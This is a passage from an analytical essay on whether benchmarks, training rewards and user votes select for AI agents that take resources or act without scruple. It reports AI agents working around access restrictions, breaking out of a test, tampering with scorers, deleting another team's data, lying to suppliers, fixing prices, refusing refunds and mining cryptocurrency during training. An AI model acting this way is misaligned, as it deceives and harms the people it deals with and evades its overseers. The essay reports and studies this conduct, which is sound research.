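METR's tasks give an agent very little reason to accumulate resources. Each task is self-contained and has a clear end, and anything the agent has left over doesn't add to its score or help in the next task. The agent from the cloud-credit example that moved $400 into a private account would only waste a few steps by doing so here. A higher time horizon requires recovering from errors and making skillful use of what the task provides, but it doesn't require a surplus, unlike a high score in a simulated vending business that is scored on its bank balance.

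Long tasks in themselves mainly select for directed competence, with some instrumental acquisition where extra tools or memory help. The remaining worry is that an agent may learn on closed tasks that more access is usually useful, then generalize that lesson to settings where it can take real resources. The ROME incident, in which a coding agent mined cryptocurrency during training, is one reason to take this worry seriously.

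### Persistence that continues past a restriction

An automatic score for finished tasks treats all obstacles alike. If a broken link or a locked page stops an agent from getting a file, the agent earns the point by getting the file some other way, even though the link broke by accident and someone locked the page on purpose.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions. In most of them, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world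 impact minimal.

The link-shortening case looks almost exactly like good error recovery, because Claude found another route after the first one failed. Claude seems to have been trying to finish its task in each of these categories, and none of them involves stockpiling money or access for later.

Anthropic's assessment of more serious incidents, from cybersecurity exercises in which Claude was instructed to attack, supports the same conclusion. Claude kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, except in some cases where it tried to end the task. It didn't hide evidence or try to coordinate with other agents. However, when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the greater risk of harm and still went ahead with offensive actions. That is a serious failure of restraint, but it can be explained without an acquisitive goal.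 The assessment is Anthropic's account of its own models.

In a worse case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. These agents extended their reach, apparently for the sake of a test score.

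Ordinary users complain about milder versions of this behavior. Reward Hacking in the Wild collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents under the title *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. The largest category is overeagerness, at 43.4%, while unauthorized access accounts for 6.6% and misuse of credentials for 1.4%. About 79% of the reports describe negligible or minor harm. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model labelled them, and people who post complaints are not a random sample, so the percentages don't measure how often agents misbehave.

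A small change in scoring can determine whether an agent that stops at restrictions outscores one that works around them. Suppose that one task in 20 has a restriction that blocks every permitted route, and that two agents each solve 80% of the other tasks. The agent that stops at restrictions scores 76%. The agent that works around them, and then succeeds at its usual rate, scores 80%. That four-point gap is far larger than the tenth of a point that separated two leading candidates for the German and English model. But if the developer counts stopping as correct on the blocked tasks and a workaround as failure, the first agent scores 81% and the second 76%.

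METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success would have made the model's time horizon at least 23 times as long. A developer who used an unchecked score as reward would be training the model to cheat.

### Capability and restraint in the same model

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of such behaviour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, as Faisal describes it, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are some of the results:

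| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates are rough estimates. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order near the top is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be due to chance.

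Hong notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. So a model can be among the most capable in the world and rarely cheat on these tasks. Developers also don't seem to face a fixed trade-off between capability and restraint, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. These results are decent evidence that selecting for capability doesn't have to drive out restraint.

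Low cheating rates are weaker evidence that the best models have ample restraint, because strong agents may cheat less simply because they can do ordinary tasks honestly. The better test is what they do when they can't complete a task honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model in June 2026, cheated so much on METR's tasks that METR couldn't give it a reliable score. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it leaves the scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. AISI treats its own rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor may miss some cheating.

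Restraint isn't a single trait, either. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but were among the best on a test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions. A developer who selects against one kind of misbehaviour can't assume that other kinds will decline with it. A low cheating rate, for example, is weak evidence that an agent would return money without being asked.

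Published cheating rates make it easier for buyers to choose restrained models. A customer who would never have noticed a deleted file can now compare models before choosing one, which has the same effect as noticing more violations in the two-agent market. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. If developers start to compete on these rates, they will have an incentive to reduce cheating in general, but also to reduce only the kinds that a test like this can detect.

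## A simulated vending business scored by its bank balance

Vending-Bench 2, a business simulation by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, scores agents solely on the money they have left over, which counts for nothing in METR's tasks. If choosing agents by results favours acquisitive or unscrupulous ones anywhere, it should do so here.

### How the simulation works

The first version, Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), tested whether language models could stay coherent over long periods while running a business. Performance often deteriorated even though each task was simple. Backlund and Petersson also noted that running a vending machine involves acquiring capital and managing resources, abilities that people could use for harmful as well as useful purposes.

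Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and collects the cash. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week, among other things. The agent pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and its run ends if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

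The second version is harsher than the first, because the company had learned from running real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the deal after agreeing to it. Reliable suppliers go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds, which reduce the agent's score. The instructions tell the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, the only thing that will count. The usual score is the mean final balance over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description of the test, gives Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

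In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each has its own score. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the agents know their rivals are AI systems but see only human pseudonyms, so they can't tell which model they are dealing with. An agent can also report a rival to management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and none led to any action.

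The restrained agent in the made-up market could win because customers punished violations. The Arena has very little such punishment, so its rules probably favour unscrupulous agents more than most real markets do.

### Money and conduct in 2026

The balances below come from agents playing alone. The conduct comes from both versions of the test.

| Model | Mean final balance, alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
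| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Invented rival quotes, lied about refunds, formed price cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Much the same |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and paid refunds; accounts of cartels differ |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Far below Opus 4.7 | Some price-fixing, no other deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Price-fixing, a false quote, a plan to control a rival's supplies |
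| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No lies to suppliers found; paid refunds |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined cartels, paid almost no refunds |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

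Opus 4.6 drew attention early in the year because it made much more money than its rivals. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 made just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, and that it had formed a cartel in the Arena. Opus 4.7 then made nearly $3,000 more than Opus 4.6 while behaving in much the same way. Both models used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

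GPT-5.5 was the first sign that an agent could win without this. It made less than Opus 4.7 when each played alone but more when they met in the Arena. Both models received hundreds of refund requests there, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none. But Andon has given conflicting accounts of whether GPT-5.5 joins price cartels. In its first report, the company said that GPT-5.5 had taken part in cartels, the one finding it called slightly worrying. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in June, says that GPT-5.5 never accepts an invitation to collude. The June statement covers five games against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so GPT-5.5 may have behaved differently against different rivals.

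In late May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the model was better aligned but performed worse. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models. In one game it raised its drink prices by about 34% as part of a deal, then wrote approvingly that the collusion had held. But Andon Labs found none of the lying or attempts to control competitors that it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

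Fable 5 brought some of that back two weeks later. It planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also told a supplier about a lower offer that didn't exist. In the five Arena games, it was the only model to propose price-fixing, and it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Playing alone, it made less money than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

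Andon Labs found Fable 5's reasoning more striking than its actions. The model called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run proposed it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers pushed it to. The testers speculate that its limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than how much harm the act does.

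GPT-6 Astra took the lead in September with $15,515 and, as far as Andon Labs could tell, never lied. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then tested three more models, with six solo runs each and four Arena games between them. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, but it was the first GPT model Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers, and it sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

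The newest leader is Gemini 4 Carbon, with $16,484 by mid-November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. The leader made about a quarter of what Andon thinks a strong human strategy would make.

### What Opus 5 did alone and what it did in the Arena

Opus 5 earned its record balance of $11,182 in a run without rival agents. Press reports often combined this with a different result. TechRepublic, for instance, wrote that the model set the record while competing against other agents and breaking agreements with them.

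The broken agreements happened in the Arena, where Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. It broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but it later moved towards similar deals. Despite this, it came second, with a final balance of about $7,000, compared with about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3,200 for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed.

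Breaking a truce is also odd to count alongside the cartels and the invented supplier quotes, which are more clearly misconduct. It shows bad faith towards a rival, but if the truce was a deal to keep prices high, customers are better off without it.

The record is also less impressive because Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, and Andon Labs reports a margin of error of more than $1,000 for each model's mean. GPT-6 Astra's lead of more than $4,000 over Opus 5 is much harder to attribute to luck.

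### Whether misconduct earns money

Across models, more misconduct doesn't go with a higher balance. Among the nine models in the table with exact balances, the six that lied to suppliers averaged $10,723 and the three that apparently didn't averaged $10,886. The difference is negligible, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The comparison also mixes dishonesty with general ability, since a later model may be better at everything.

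Comparing models from the same developer helps a little. Opus 4.8 looks at first like a clear case of honesty costing money, because its conduct improved and its balance fell. But Andon Labs found several other causes:

- It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership".
- It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.
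- It often left its machine mostly empty.
- It priced a Coke well above its Arena competitors and wouldn't lower the price when sales stopped.

None of these except the negotiating has much to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 also made far more money when the testers lowered its reasoning effort from the maximum. At the maximum it wrote about five times as much reasoning, which filled its working memory and forced the software to condense older material more than twice as often. The testers suspect that it was forgetting things. Since less reasoning improved its results so much, scruples were presumably not the main thing holding it back.

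Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes when negotiating and got much lower prices, which may have given it some of its advantage. Individual lies can certainly save money. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price, saving it 26% on every can. Another time, it multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's price list.

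These are deliberate falsehoods rather than slips of memory. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the text the model could see as it wrote, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up, so some lies probably go uncounted.

Refusing refunds, by contrast, saves little money. Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. If the $655 covers the same six games, honest refunds cost about $109 a game, or 1.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and effort because there was no clear penalty, and it was right about the penalty.

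Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels, but that can't explain why it made 17% less than Opus 5. The drop was in the solo test, where there is nobody to collude with.

Skill appears to affect the balance far more than dishonesty does. The best models in the simulation kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and found goods at good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for better suppliers. GPT-6 Astra evidently did this without lying. The balance therefore selects for persistence, as METR's long tasks do, and also for commercial ability. The estimated human strategy is still about four times as profitable as the best model, so agents have a lot to gain from honest improvement.

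### What a buyer or a developer would select

A company that picked an agent in September purely by its bank balance would have chosen GPT-6 Astra, which was honest. The choice would have been close if the company had also counted fees, which for a simulated year are $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After fees, Astra's lead falls from $1,087 to $381, which is well within the noise. A small change in fees or luck could therefore decide whether the company gets an honest agent or one that lies, even if the company never considered honesty.

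Training could select for false quotes more strongly than a developer choosing among finished models would. Finished models differ in many ways, and those differences will hide a saving of $109. Reinforcement learning compares attempts by a single model, so if the reward is the balance, even a small average gain from false quotes will make them more common. The lack of a correlation across the models in the table doesn't rule this out.

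Andon Labs thinks something similar has already happened, and that models misbehave where their training environments rewarded it. That is plausible, but the test results can't confirm it because they show only how the models behave, not what caused that behaviour. *AutoVend (2026)*, which presents a newer benchmark for vending agents, makes the related point that final balances reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Several newer benchmarks therefore also record how agents progress or which actions made and lost them money. A developer could use the same records to penalise a false quote even in a profitable run.

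### An instruction to do whatever it takes

The obvious objection is that this behaviour shows little because the agents were following orders. Their prompt contained one goal, a statement that nothing else counts, and no limits. An honest person can bluff in a board game such as Diplomacy, and a model that recognises a game might reasonably do the same.

However, Diplomacy players have all agreed to be deceived. The vending prompt doesn't mention lying, and a human manager given the same instruction by an employer would not usually take it as permission to cheat suppliers. GPT-6 Astra made more money with the same prompt than any of the models that lied. So the prompt doesn't force an agent to lie, although it very likely makes lying more common. TechRepublic cites research on AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour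 in every model tested. Running one model with and without a rule against lying would measure how much money honesty costs much better than comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8.

The prompt matters even more when judging what the agents want. In the cloud-credit example, the agent that moved $400 into a private account was suspicious because its job didn't require the money. Here the agent's job is to accumulate money, so directed competence completely explains why it would pile up $15,000 in a year. Fable 5's plan to control a rival's supplies does involve seeking power over another agent, but only as a way to raise the balance it had been told to raise. This is instrumental acquisition, and it isn't evidence of a lasting wish for money or influence.

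### Agents that know they are in a simulation

The models often realise that the business is simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. The test may therefore overstate how badly a model that reasons this way would treat customers in a real shop.

The same awareness can also make an agent look better than it is. Opus 4.8 once turned down a price-fixing deal because it was "probably against the rules", and at other times it wondered what punishments the simulation might contain. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to collude because it valued integrity more than short-term gains. Both models refused, but an agent that refuses only because it fears punishment has no reason to do so once it is sure nobody is checking.

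Suspicion can also spoil the measurement of ability, as it did with Fable 5.2. The model knew it was being tested and recalled the benchmark's paper, including that every product had a reference price and a base level of sales. According to 新智元, it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions, and doubted that the businesses it dealt with were real. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. Andon attributes only part of the model's low score to this caution. The company also tests agents in real shops with real money, which avoids some of these problems.

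### Few runs, and one company's reading of them

Most of the claims about conduct rest on four to six Arena games per model. The company ran more simulations to compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to form cartels, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but its rate of emails about coordinating prices was still more than double that of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is probably more inclined to form cartels, but this is not certain.

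Behaviour repeated within a run is better evidence than you might expect from so few runs. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals to collude and Opus 4.7's hundreds of unpaid refunds are clearly habits of some kind. But Andon designs the test, reads the transcripts, decides what counts as misconduct and chooses which examples to publish. Its two accounts of GPT-5.5 show how much a short summary can depend on which games it covers.

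### Anthropic's figures for Opus 5

Anthropic assessed Opus 5 much more favourably. TechFeed reports that on 25 July 2026, the day after the Arena games, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. In Andon's tests, Opus 5 invented supplier quotes and Opus 4.8 did not. If Anthropic's comparison included Opus 4.8, the two sets of tests rank these models in opposite orders.

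Both can be correct, because a rate of deception is an average over whatever situations the tester includes, and most of them will not offer an agent money for lying. Like Muir's commercial hens, whose extra aggression showed only in shared cages, a model could be honest in nearly all its conversations and still lie to suppliers when its score depends on their prices. A company that wants an AI system to answer questions should probably give more weight to Anthropic's figure, while one that wants an agent to buy its stock should look at the supplier emails.

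In Gray Swan's tests, Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5 and refused to join any cartel, but it still lied to suppliers. Anthropic seems to have removed some kinds of misconduct between the two versions but not others. Neither version is known to have tried to make money without being asked.

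## A coding agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

The best-known report of an AI agent trying to make money without being asked concerns ROME, a coding agent from a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that during training an agent used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means running calculations that a digital currency's network pays for in new coins. This would be a real example of selection for acquiring resources if the training had rewarded the mining, but the team published no evidence that it did, and the mining could have arisen in several other ways.

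### How the team trained ROME

ROME has 30 billion parameters and builds on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The team designed it for long jobs in a command-line terminal, such as repairing software. It solved 57.4% of the tasks on one version of SWE-bench, compared with 46.3% for a Qwen coding model of the same size. During training, each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment where it could run code without affecting anything outside. The team's ROCK software managed the sandboxes, and its ROLL software ran the reinforcement learning.

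The team first continued pretraining a Qwen3 model on code and reasoning, then on recordings of stronger "teacher" models at work, including Claude and a larger Qwen model. Next, they used supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples. For reinforcement learning, they selected roughly 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty from about 60,000 candidates.

An attempt earned a positive reward only if it passed all of a task's unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does what it should. The team split each attempt into chunks, most of which ended with the agent using a tool, and gave each chunk the credit

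G = γ^Δ × R

where R is the final reward, Δ is the chunk's distance from the end of the attempt, and γ is a discount of at most 1. With a discount of 0.95, for example, a chunk 20 places before the end gets about 36% of the credit that the last one gets. Money, computing power and access don't appear in this reward, so mining could have gained from it only by going along with passed tests.

### What the firewall caught

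Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. They included traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal network resources. The team suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs.

The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. In the logs, the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic. The team describes an agent diverting graphics processors from training to mining, and an agent opening a connection to an outside computer that could let someone there get past the firewall. Neither act was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks.

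In response, the team sorted the problems in its logs into three groups: safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. It gathered examples of risky situations and built a system that plants hazards in ordinary tasks, such as a malicious file in a code repository. It also produced example solutions that avoid the hazards, for use in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) adds that the researchers tightened the model's restrictions, but the team mentions only the new data and tests in its own account.

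### What "instrumental side effects" means

The team explains the behaviours as "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools freely under reinforcement learning. "Side effects" suggests that nothing in the training aimed at mining, but "instrumental" is ambiguous. It could mean only that the mining arose in the course of using tools, or that the mining was useful for some further end, as in instrumental acquisition. The team names no such end and quotes no reasoning in which an agent explains why it mined.

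News reports attributed motives to the agent that the team had not reported. The passage attracted little attention until March 2026, when Alexander Long, who runs the AI company Pluralis, posted it on X. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) then said that the agent "apparently decided on its own" that more computing resources and money would help it complete its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* described the mining as a way to get a high reward, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to instrumental convergence. The number of reports adds little, because they all rely on the same few paragraphs. Even the entry in an international incident database, OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining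 and Network Tunneling* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of press coverage.

Mining probably wouldn't have helped the agent with its task, which is another problem for The Block's explanation. The agent diverted processors the team already had, leaving less computing power for the task, and it is hard to see how any coins it gained would help code pass its unit tests. The team had removed tasks that relied on unreliable outside services, and the remaining tasks were self-contained, like METR's, so leftover money would have had no later use.

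An incident involving an OpenAI agent is a much clearer example of instrumental acquisition, because the agent had an obvious use for the money. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, the agent took funds during a test to pay a transaction fee required to finish its task.

### Trying an action and being rewarded for it

During reinforcement learning, a model tries many useless or harmful actions. Seeing an action in one attempt shows only that the model could already produce it. Training selects the action only if the next update makes it more likely, which depends on how attempts with the action score compared with attempts without it.

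Suppose that an agent makes 100 attempts at similar tasks and mines in 10 of them. Of the 90 attempts without mining, 36 pass the tests, or 40%. If the next version of the agent simply copied the successful attempts, its rate of mining would depend on how many of the 10 mining attempts passed:

| Mining attempts that pass | Share of successful attempts with mining |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 5% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% |
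| 6 of 10 | 14% |

Mining becomes more common only in the last case. In the middle case it earns reward four times, but its share doesn't change because the other attempts earn reward equally often. So even if a mining agent passes its tests, that doesn't show that training favours mining. The first case may be the most realistic, since mining takes processors away from other work.

ROME's training could still reinforce a useless action by chance, because it gave some credit to every chunk of a successful attempt, including chunks that contributed nothing. The team also trained ROME to imitate steps from successful attempts, both its own and its teachers'. If one of those examples had included a mining step, ROME would have learned to copy it whether or not the step had helped.

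Rare actions also spread slowly. According to Reflection AI's equation, if two behaviours have the same advantage in reward, the log-odds of one that appears in 1 in 10,000 attempts change about 2,500 times more slowly than those of one that appears in half of attempts. The team doesn't report how often its agents mined. If they mined very rarely, even a helpful form of mining might hardly have spread by the end of training.

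The team does not report what rewards the mining episodes received or whether their number changed over time. It found "no clear temporal pattern" in the violations, which is slight evidence against steady growth. But the team was describing firewall alerts while it was still looking for an intruder, and the number of alerts is a poor measure of how many attempts involved mining.

It isn't certain that the agent was ROME. The team mentions reinforcement learning records and blames reinforcement learning for the behaviour, which points to ROME or an earlier version of it. But the team describes the incident in its section on preparing data, says it happened while generating recorded attempts, and then describes the safety examples it made for "subsequent" training. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* therefore asks whether the agent was one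 of the teachers, the models whose attempts were being recorded. If so, reward could not have reinforced the mining in that model, because the team was only recording its work. Mining could have reached ROME through the recordings, but the team kept only those that passed the tests and checked whether the behaviour matched the purpose of the task.

### Other ways the mining could have started

The mining may have come from simple exploration. Cointelegraph's *AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining during training, researchers say* describes the behaviour as emerging while the agent tried different ways to interact with its environment. The team trained ROME on more than a million recorded attempts, and in a million attempts, something with a one in 100,000 chance will happen about ten times. This explains why a large training project would come across strange behaviour, but not why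 the behaviour was mining, since a model doesn't start a cryptocurrency miner through random actions.

The model could, however, have learned about miners from text. Its training data included code from about a million repositories and terminal sessions from developer forums, with tasks in debugging and system administration. Mining software comes up often in that kind of work because criminals install it on other people's servers. Trend Micro's *Cryptojacking attacks target Alibaba ECS instances* documents such campaigns against Alibaba's own cloud, and Alibaba Cloud advises customers who suspect an infection to look for unknown programs that use a lot of processing power. A model trained on this material might well associate overloaded servers with miners and run one where it shouldn't.

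Something like this may have happened. Another commenter on the LessWrong post quotes a statement on X and attributes it to Alibaba. According to the statement, a model had to investigate abnormal processor use on a server and simulated a miner so that there would be a suspicious program to find. If this is accurate, the model created the miner for a security exercise, not to make money.

But the statement doesn't fit the team's account very well. It says that everything happened inside an isolated sandbox, with no outside effects, and that the safety monitoring caught the problem immediately. *Let It Flow* describes behaviour beyond the sandbox, real processors diverted from training, and a team that at first suspected an intruder. A miner built as a prop also wouldn't explain the connection to an outside computer. The statement is second-hand, however, and may cover only one of several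 episodes.

Malicious software would explain that connection better. A reply in *sfv's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, suggests that the agent may have installed a software package containing an attacker's code. A way in from outside would be very useful to an attacker looking for processors to mine with, but of little use to an agent already working inside Alibaba's cloud. Attackers do use AI tools in this way. Chang (2026), in *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails*, reports a warning from China's cybersecurity agency CNCERT that malicious add-ons for AI systems can trick users into running mining software.

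The team's comparison of timestamps can't rule out an infected package, because the suspicious traffic would still begin when the agent ran code, and the agent's logs would still contain the step that led to it. heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the researchers excluded planted instructions and any other manipulation, but the team states only that the task prompts didn't ask for mining or for the outside connection. A careful reader of the logs might have noticed an infected package, and the team may have looked for one, but it doesn't describe such a check.

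The infected package is the better explanation of the outside connection, and the security exercise is a good explanation of the mining if the statement on X is genuine. Either explanation could be true even if mining never earned an agent a higher reward.

### Records that would show selection

The team probably has, or once had, the records needed to find out whether training favoured mining. Three comparisons would help most:

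| Record | Result if training selected for mining |
|---|---|
| Reward for attempts at the same task with and without mining | Higher with mining |
| Share of attempts with mining at each stage of training | Rises, with the mix of tasks held constant |
| Behaviour of earlier and later checkpoints on new tasks | Later checkpoints mine more often |

Holding the tasks constant matters because a batch of security exercises could produce more mining without any change in the model. The first comparison would also need a fair number of cases. If 40% of ordinary attempts pass and the team has 50 attempts with mining, luck alone would put the pass rate of those 50 at least ten points above or below 40% about one time in five.

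An even better test would be for the team to continue training twice from the same checkpoint, once with the mining episodes in the updates and once without them. If only the model trained on those episodes went on to mine more, and repeated experiments gave the same result, reward would be the likely cause. To show that training selected for acquiring resources in general, rather than just for running one mining program, that model would also have to gather other resources more often, such as extra storage or access it didn't need.

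The account that received the coins would help identify an outside cause. A stranger's account written into a downloaded package would suggest an attacker. An account the agent had created for itself would be much more worrying. An invalid account would be consistent with the security exercise.

Outsiders can do only part of this. The team released ROME's parameters, so anyone can give the finished model spare processors and see whether it mines. But the safety training that followed the incident may have removed the behavior, so finding no mining would reveal little about the model that set off the alerts. Testing that model would require the earlier checkpoints.

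## Chat models chosen by user votes and A/B tests

ROME was rewarded for passing automatic tests. Developers of chat models rely much more on people's opinions, which they collect through public votes, thumbs-up buttons and A/B tests. An A/B test randomly gives each user one of two versions of a product and compares what the two groups do. None of these measures rewards a model for getting money or servers, but they may reward it for gaining influence over its users.

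### How votes become a ranking

The best-known public vote is on Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. It is unrelated to Vending-Bench Arena. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. By June 2026 visitors had cast 82 million votes, according to the research firm Sacra.

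Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also works for ranking sports teams. In the version that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the strengths of the two models. The software looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. It can therefore compare two models that never met, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them, and a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one.

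Published scores usually put these strengths on the scale that chess players use, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a release of the site's ranking software, includes an example with a score of 1124 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1067 for a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The gap is 57 points, so Gemini's chance of winning a vote between them is

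1 / (1 + 10^(−57/400)) ≈ 0.58

or 58%. Gemini came first in that ranking and Maverick ninth, yet voters with a preference would choose Maverick about 42 times in 100.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that blind voting prevents a model's reputation from influencing votes. Blind voting also prevents voters from favouring a model they have grown fond of. Conversations in the early data averaged only 1.3 exchanges, so a vote mostly records a first impression.

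### Private variants and the best score

Developers can use Arena to decide which model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million contests among 243 models and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under disguised names, then published only the best result. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025.

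Picking the top score selects partly for luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. They scored 1069 and 1052, a gap well within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for another release scored 1097 and 1059, a larger gap that may reflect a real difference.

Arena replied that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain fades as new votes arrive. The figure is plausible, because a score based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from simulations, including 100 points for ten variants in one place and 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread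 of scores arbitrarily.

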